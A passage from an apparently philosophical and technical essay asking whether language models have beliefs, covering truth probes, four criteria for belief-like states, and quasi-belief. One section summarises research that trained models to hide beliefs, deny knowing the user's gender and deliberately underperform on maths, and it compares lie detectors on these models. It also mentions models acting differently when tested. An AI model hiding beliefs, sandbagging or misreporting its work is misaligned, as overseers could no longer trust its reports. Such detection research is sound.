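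They borrow the idea from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also gave a more detailed example about weakly electric fish, which locate objects with an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and learned that such broad signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

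Friedman and Duede cite a study by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked language models for their opinions and then observed their choices. For instance, a model might say whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about an issue, both their opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

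That helps someone deciding whether to trust a model after a long conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model has changed its beliefs or only the role it is playing. The electric fish are a better argument for the proposal, because researchers used the fish's behaviour to work out where to look inside them. A similar study of truth directions would first find situations where a model that believed a claim would act differently from one playing a part, then measure the direction in those situations. Friedman and Duede accept that results from one setting may not hold in another, and regard this as appropriate caution.

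### Whether it matters how a system does it

Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour is not enough to establish intelligence or understanding, because it matters how a system produces that behaviour. The argument applies to belief as well. When a child passes a psychological test, we conclude that she is thinking partly because we know her brain resembles an adult's. We have no such background knowledge about language models, so the same performance is weaker evidence that they are thinking.

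His most extreme example is a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which philosophers call Blockhead. It stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation up to some length, and looks up the next one. It would talk just like someone with beliefs without working anything out.

Grzankowski also discusses a mechanism that Wang and colleagues found in a small GPT-2 model. Given "John and Mary went to the shops, and John gave the milk to", the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the remaining one, "Mary". The model appears to understand who gave what to whom, but this procedure doesn't use the meaning of "gave".

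Testing the model on more varied sentences could expose this procedure. In "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary was thirsty, so John gave the milk to", both names occur twice, so the procedure leaves no name, but anyone who understands the sentence can tell that Mary got the milk. Investigators exposed Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, in a similar way. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he had been responding to people's unintended cues. The GPT-2 example therefore shows that looking inside a model can suggest which behaviour to test, and testing that behaviour could then reveal the difference.

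Blockhead is a more serious problem for Dennett and Schwitzgebel, because no conversation within its limits could expose it. They could reply that nobody will ever build one. Smith and colleagues point out that storing every possible output of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. This removes the practical worry, but anyone who is sure Blockhead would have no beliefs still has a reason to think belief depends on more than behaviour.

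### Evidence from agents

Herrmann and Levinstein's practical argument for looking inside language models was that a model's behaviour provides less evidence of belief than a person's. This was a reasonable description of chatbots. If Maria says there is plenty of milk and then goes out to buy some, her action shows that she didn't believe what she said. When a chatbot contradicts itself, Smith and colleagues note, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. They suggest studying agents instead, since an agent can do things that conflict with what it says.

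Models now work as agents that run code, search the web and send emails, so researchers generally have plenty of behaviour to study. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), for example, twenty models from ten providers chose between tasks and then carried out the ones they chose. Researchers can also put a model in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail, which nobody can do with a person. An agent that reports a successful backup but won't delete the original files provides the same sort of evidence as Maria's trip to the shop.

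It is still hard to know what the agent wants. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because we can be fairly sure that it wants food, safety or a mate. Smith and colleagues point out that we can't be this sure about what language models want. The agent that keeps the original files may doubt that the backup worked, or may have a habit of never deleting anything. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The scarcity argument is now much weaker, but we still have good reason to look inside the model to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour.

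### Testing a detector without known beliefs

To test whether a probe can detect when a model asserts something it doesn't believe, researchers need examples where they already know what the model believes. But if they could reliably tell what it believes, they would already have a belief detector.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined the usual ways of producing such examples. One is to find out what a model believes in one context and then use a different prompt to make it assert the opposite, but the new prompt may change the belief. When the researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity. But when they gave it characters from a well-known honesty test, it almost always went back to being Gemini once they told it to stop role-playing.

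A model may also treat the situation as fiction. In one scenario from the same test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini described its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring him that everything was safe. Gemini's answer reads like a scene from a novel, and the model probably wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Training a model to assert a falsehood doesn't solve the problem either. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might produce the words as a reflex. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and for most of them it finds little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

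Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some treated the user as a woman or as a man but denied knowing the user's gender. Others invented citations or deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

They also tested some of the models on tasks where the belief was relevant but the user didn't ask about it. When a user asked for a French sentence about going to the bakery, a model trained to think of the user as a woman wrote "allée", the feminine form. In these tasks, the intended gender appeared in the answers or reasoning 60 per cent of the time for the older version of Qwen and 78 per cent for the newer one. The researchers did not expect 100 per cent, because a model could complete many of them without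 using the belief.

They then compared how well several detectors caught these trained-in lies and lies that models were prompted to tell. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
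|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe on the answer did little better than guessing on lies the models had been trained to tell, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Part of the drop therefore comes from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. When they prompted models, rather than training them, to hide the user's gender, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, while the other two detectors stayed near chance. Training seems to have weakened the "did you lie?" probe, whereas the others failed on this kind of lie even without it. All three detectors are designed to detect signs of lying, so their failure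 does not show that the models had no truth direction.

The best detector of trained-in lies was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen the test cases for reasoning that revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though these detectors may help as part of a wider investigation.

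Researchers could make the test fairer by using only behaviour, such as the French translations, to choose their test cases. The word "allée" is evidence that the model takes the user to be female, whatever its reasoning contains and whatever a probe detects. Comparing probes with detectors that read the reasoning on such cases would therefore favour neither method.

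## Four criteria for a belief-like representation and how models score

A fair test of belief detectors also needs a standard for what they should detect. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed the most developed standard for when an internal state of a language model is worth treating as a belief. They call a state that meets this standard belief-like.

Economists have a neat way to measure beliefs in people. They ask a forecaster for the probability x of an event, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is 0.7 can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7 but only 70 cents for saying 1, so honesty pays. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody can pay a language model, which might not care about money anyway. They therefore look inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps to determine the output.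 They judge any candidate by four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | A state that fails only this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The verdicts are mostly right where the model should know the answer | One learned from hoax atlases, which puts every city in the wrong country |
| Coherence | The verdicts fit together logically and survive rewording | One that marks two statements as true, but not the same two joined by "and" |
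| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works on every topic | One that puts truths about cities at one end of a direction and truths about numbers at the other |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | The record of the empty milk carton that the first shopping assistant ignored |

The criteria are meant to identify states that play the role of belief inside the model and are useful to people trying to understand it.

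### Accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model does well. If a state is often wrong and its errors don't affect the model's performance, something other than belief explains the model's success. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, so they can't use statements such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although we often most want to know a model's opinion on statements like these.

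The requirement seems unfair to a model that has learned from misleading text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare researchers who train a model on such text to Descartes's demon, who deceives a person about everything. An alternative is to require that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which is close to Lewis's version of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein think this position is defensible but impractical, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. True beliefs also explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Still, Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might be a better standard for models trained on specially written text.

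Accuracy is not enough, because Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on their own data and failed when the sentences contained "not".

### Coherence

If we read a state's verdicts as probabilities, coherence means they obey the laws of probability. Suppose "Paris is in France" gets 0.9 and "Proust was a French author" gets 0.8. Then "Paris is not in France" should get 0.1, and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should get between 0.7 and 0.8. Herrmann and Levinstein also want "The cup is to the right of the dog" to get the same verdict as "The dog is to the left of the cup", even though no rule for "and", "or" or "not" connects them.

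Theories of rational belief generally include rules of coherence, and a measurement that changed with the wording of a claim would be unreliable. Coherence also lets us treat the model as having one view of the world. If a model accepted that seven is larger than two but denied that two is smaller than or equal to seven, we wouldn't know what it believed.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Because truths never contradict one another, a state whose verdicts were all correct would automatically be coherent. A coherence test is therefore most informative where the verdicts are wrong or nobody can check them.

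A state can be coherent without being a belief. Contrast-consistent search looked for coherent directions, but often found ones that tracked something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give "true at world w", where w is any possible world, as an example of a coherent property, so a direction that tracked what is true in a consistent novel would also be coherent.

### Uniformity

Researchers can only check a probe on questions with known answers, but they want to use it on questions whose answers they don't know. This works only if the model represents truth the same way for both, which is the main reason for requiring uniformity. The usual test is to train a probe on some topics and apply it to others. Passing this test isn't enough to make a representation belief-like, since a direction that recorded whether a sentence contained "not" could work equally well on every topic.

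Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. Suppose a model represents the truth of simple statements at layer 10 and of statements joined by "and" at layer 15. A probe restricted to one layer would miss one of the two kinds. If researchers had a rule for which layer to read for each kind, they could decode both, and the representation would count as highly uniform.

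*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of such a rule, for models that reason in writing. Linear probes on single tokens levelled off at about 55 per cent accuracy, and probes on complete sentences exceeded 69 per cent. When the researchers clustered the activations and trained a separate probe for each cluster, accuracy reached about 78 per cent. They suggest that truth is piecewise linear, meaning that a straight line separates true from false within each cluster but no single line does so across all of them.

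A rule like this needs limits, because any model would count as uniform if researchers could use a different probe for every sentence. The rule also has to select a probe without relying on the answer.

### Use

Beliefs guide action, so a belief-like state should affect the model's output in the right way. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then moves the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper because a newspaper offers some protection, it was probably relying on that state. If the edit had merely confused the model, it might just as easily have chosen the apple.

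Testing use is harder for truth than for grammar, where researchers know which word an edit should make more likely. The effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help a model whether its goal is to inform or to deceive, but it would write different things in each case. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody has a general test for use, because nobody knows the overall procedure a model uses to turn its beliefs into text.

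### Degrees and changes over time

Each criterion is a matter of degree. People contradict themselves too, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make it helpful to speak of beliefs. They set no minimum score and don't say how to weigh a high score on one criterion against a low score on another. So two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a state is belief-like.

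The criteria also apply to a model at a single moment, whereas we expect a person's beliefs to last and to change sensibly. The standard rule for changing them is conditionalisation, on which your credence in A after learning E should equal your earlier credence in A given E:

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E)

Suppose you think a bakery is as likely to be open as closed. Its lights are on 90 per cent of the time when it is open and 30 per cent when it is closed. Seeing the lights on should raise your credence that it is open from 0.5 to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75.

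Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief-like states must follow any such rule. Philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time, and researchers had few methods for tracking a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to demand stability while training is changing the weights, but think it may be reasonable to require some stability within a conversation.

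The lack of a stability requirement matters for role-play. In the scripted argument that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a probe's classifications of claims about consciousness switched with the speaker. The classifications could have been coherent at every moment, and an accuracy test couldn't settle the matter because nobody can label the claims true or false. A stability requirement would count against calling the underlying representation a belief.

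### Testing the criteria on language models

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to models that generate text one token at a time. They trained controlled linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. (Controls such as Hewitt and Liang's random labels help to show that a probe isn't just memorising.)

| Criterion | How they tested it | Result |
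|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false | Strong in large models |
| Use | Moving activations along the probes' directions | Reliably changed the models' behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied to other datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

This is better than one would expect from the early probes, but the last two rows need careful interpretation. Applying a probe to another dataset tests coherence in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense only if the datasets contain logically related statements, such as negations. Otherwise it is closer to a test of uniformity.

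A probe trained on diverse data can also work on many topics when the model has no common representation of truth. Suppose true and false statements about cities have the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about numbers have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe with the weights (1, 1) classifies all of them correctly, although the model represents truth in a different direction for each topic. Researchers could detect this by testing the probe on a topic left out of training, or by moving activations along (1, 0) and checking whether the model's answers about numbers change.

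Other studies of uniformity are less encouraging. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that the directions for correct answers in different tasks were almost at right angles, and attributes the poor transfer of probes between tasks to this. The poor transfer is stronger evidence against uniformity than the angles, which are weak evidence for the reasons given earlier. Orgad and colleagues had found that probes transferred between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed between dissimilar ones. A model's score for uniformity also depends partly on what researchers ask it to do. Poulis and colleagues found that explicitly asking a model to assess correctness changed the truth direction considerably, and could make probes transfer better to factual recall.

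The evidence that editing a truth direction changes a model's answers is stronger. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) computed differences in means from 80 per cent of its statements and used them to edit the activations for the rest. In LLaMA, SmolLM and Mistral models, almost every answer switched from "True" to "False" or the reverse. Qwen's answers switched less consistently, though on some datasets they all did. These are best-case results, from the layer and edit strength that switched the most answers.

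A switched label is only a small part of what a belief should affect. Goldstein and Levinstein think belief also requires dispositions to act, and they call the data on whether models have these dispositions "not decisive".

### Why single heads might do better

Mendozza and Søgaard found the results particularly encouraging for single attention heads. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the residual stream accumulates the contributions of every earlier layer. A head's output is just one contribution, before it is combined with the others.

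*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reported that probes on attention heads consistently outperformed probes on the residual stream. However, the head probes could combine many heads, while the residual-stream probes used one layer, so the comparison partly favoured the heads.

A head in Llama-3.1-8B outputs 128 numbers, so a linear probe on it has far less freedom to fit arbitrary labels than one that reads all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. But the model has 1,024 heads, and some will score well by luck. If 1,024 probes labeled 100 statements true or false at random, the best would probably get about 66 right. Researchers therefore have to choose the best head on one set of statements and measure its accuracy on another.

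Even if a few attention heads encode whether a model treats a statement as true, their outputs last no longer than other activations, so they could at most carry occurrent judgements.

### Minimal functionalism

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and that language models can have propositional attitudes on those accounts. Functionalism defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Similarly, anything that keeps time and rings when it is set to is an alarm clock, whether it contains springs or a microchip.

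According to a minimal functionalism about belief, a state is a belief if it registers how things are, fits together with other such states and guides what the system does. The system does not need consciousness, a human-like brain or a particular history.

Friedman and Duede describe the general method behind arguments of this kind. Researchers list the typical functions of belief, desire and intention, then look for an internal state that fits exactly one of the lists. If it fits only the list for belief, they classify it as a belief, so the conclusion depends on how complete the lists are.

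A hypothetical exam-marking machine illustrates what the four criteria leave out. It stores thousands of true statements from every school subject, has a program for working out "and", "or" and "not", and awards marks accordingly. Its entries are accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in marking. A minimal functionalist could accept that the machine has very simple beliefs, as some philosophers accept that thermostats do.

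Most people would rather add a requirement to the role. The machine never revises an entry, whatever evidence it receives, and it has no goals for its entries to serve. If beliefs must respond to evidence, a model could meet all four criteria without having beliefs. Researchers would also have to show that the model's verdict changes when the evidence does, one of the tests Friedman and Duede want for distinguishing belief from acceptance. Steering doesn't show this, because the experimenter changes the activation directly instead of changing the evidence.

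### Could "widely accepted" pass all four tests?

Friedman and Duede object that probes may find "reasonableness" or "being widely believed by experts" instead of truth, because labeling sentences by these properties would give nearly the same labels. For example, a state that marks a sentence as true whenever most people accept it will be accurate on settled facts and can work the same way on every topic.

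A state that tracks what people accept will also look coherent. If 98 per cent of people accept one statement and 98 per cent accept another, at least 96 per cent accept both, so the state correctly classifies the two joined by "and". Acceptance couldn't drop to half until about 25 such statements were joined. Such a state could also pass the umbrella test, because a model that stopped representing that people think umbrellas keep them dry would be less likely to recommend one, and might well choose the newspaper.

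So the answer is yes, at least with the usual test sentences. Other sentences would make the same criteria much harder to meet. The state would fail the accuracy criterion on common misconceptions and the coherence criterion on open questions such as the number of stars. The story about the museum would test whether the model uses the state as it would use truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria allow all these tests but require none of them.

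### Believers who would fail

People can have beliefs without meeting the criteria. Someone who grew up with only the hoax atlases would believe that Paris was in Spain, but would fail the accuracy criterion on all of geography.

Schwitzgebel describes an alien whose internal structure is as different from ours as possible. It sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and thinks less of anyone who chooses to wear them. Most of us would naturally say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. It might use a different internal code for every subject, but nobody would check whether it does before attributing the belief.

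Use is a harder case. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that think about the weather but cannot act. Schwitzgebel thinks we can still attribute beliefs to a being with an excuse for not acting, such as paralysis. He is less willing to do so for people without an excuse. His example in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* is a parent who sincerely says that children's happiness matters more than their grades but is generally more pleased by good grades than by signs of emotional health.

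The distinction also applies to a language model that records that the milk has run out but doesn't order more. Its inaction counts against a belief if it could have placed an order and its later layers didn't use the record, but not if it had no way to order.

Herrmann and Levinstein can accept most of these cases because they offer a standard for belief-like representations, not a definition of belief. They grant that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. But they also say that if no state met their criteria, it would probably not be very useful to describe language models as having beliefs. This seems too strong given the alien example, since it can be useful to attribute beliefs to a creature with no uniform code.

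### Does usefulness belong in the definition?

On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, a state that played the role of belief would not count as doing so fruitfully if nobody could measure or interpret it. Oddly, this means a model stored on a disk might have no sufficiently uniform representation in 2024 and acquire one in 2026, when someone publishes a better method for reading it, though the file has not changed.

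The consequence is harmless if "belief-like representation" is a term like "navigable river". Better boats can make a river navigable without changing its depth. Researchers who want to monitor a model reasonably want to know whether their current tools can read its states. But whether the model believes that Paris is in France shouldn't depend on those tools.

Usefulness can play a better part in choosing a concept of belief. Schwitzgebel imagines that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, whose brain has a different deep structure, only "schmelieves" it. They speak, feel and act alike. We would soon want a word for what they have in common, and he thinks it would serve us better than "believe" or "schmelieve". This argument is about which concept to use. Once we have chosen one, whether it applies to Jordan depends on facts about Jordan, not on how useful it is to apply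 it.

Despite this objection, there is still a practical reason to require accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest first finding a state that represents a model's true beliefs, then using it to look for systematically false ones. Someone testing a new thermometer likewise starts with melting ice and boiling water, whose temperatures they already know.

### Quasi-beliefs, generalised attitudes and belief*

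We could also stop asking whether models really believe anything and use a less demanding term. Philosophers have proposed several:

| Term | What a system needs to have one |
|---|---|
| Belief-like representation (Herrmann and Levinstein) | An internal state that meets the four criteria well enough |
| Generalised propositional attitude (Chalmers) | A representation or goal that says something about the world, even without a mind |
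| Quasi-belief (Chalmers) | Behaviour that we can suitably interpret as that of a believer |
| Belief* (Schwitzgebel) | The behaviour of a believer, and the cognitive dispositions that go with it |

Chalmers attributes generalised attitudes even to a thermostat, which represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. The content of a generalised attitude need not resemble a sentence, so a mouse's mental map of its surroundings also counts. He expects researchers to refine these categories as they learn more about AI systems, and to replace ordinary terms like "belief" and "desire" where those terms are too crude.

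In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He defines quasi-belief as interpretivists define belief, but uses the definition only to say what the new word means. Anyone can therefore accept that a model quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and expect it to choose Linux commands, without deciding whether it has a mind. Chalmers thinks models behave consistently enough on many subjects to have a good number of quasi-beliefs, even if they are too erratic on others.

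Schwitzgebel's belief* (pronounced with an asterisk, if anyone can manage it) leaves out the conscious experience that he considers part of full belief. A language model believes* that P if, roughly:

- It consistently says P when someone asks.
- It often brings up P where P is relevant.
- It rarely denies P or professes ignorance about it.
- It draws the obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs*.
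- These dispositions stay fairly stable unless it receives evidence against P.

The last condition requires the stability over time that Herrmann and Levinstein left open. Schwitzgebel gives an example of a model failing it. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese. The model answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought that the models of the time had no belief* on such matters, but probably had the belief* that Paris is the capital of France. There is no sharp boundary, and he recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is accurate enough for the purpose.

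The two shopping assistants show how much these terms differ. The first has an excellent truth direction but neither a quasi-belief nor a belief* that the milk has run out. The second, which orders milk, has both. No linear probe can find a truth direction in it, however, and researchers cannot yet read any belief-like representation in it. Quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, so weakening "the direction is a belief" to "the direction is a quasi-belief" turns a claim about the direction into one about behaviour.

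Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, a mind or a biological body can still use the new terms, and researchers can discuss what a model will do without first settling those questions. Critics think the terms leave too much unsettled. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in kind, not just in degree, and argues that we must eventually decide whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Chalmers could answer that the definition was not meant to settle this.

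It also remains unclear what has the attitude. Chalmers thinks the quasi-agent in a conversation is a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, two people talking to the same model at the same time are talking to two quasi-agents, which may have different quasi-beliefs.

The terms also don't help us determine what a state represents. One model might take "Antibiotics cure colds" to be true, while another only represents that many patients think so. The two have different quasi-beliefs, but we still need the same experiments to tell them apart.
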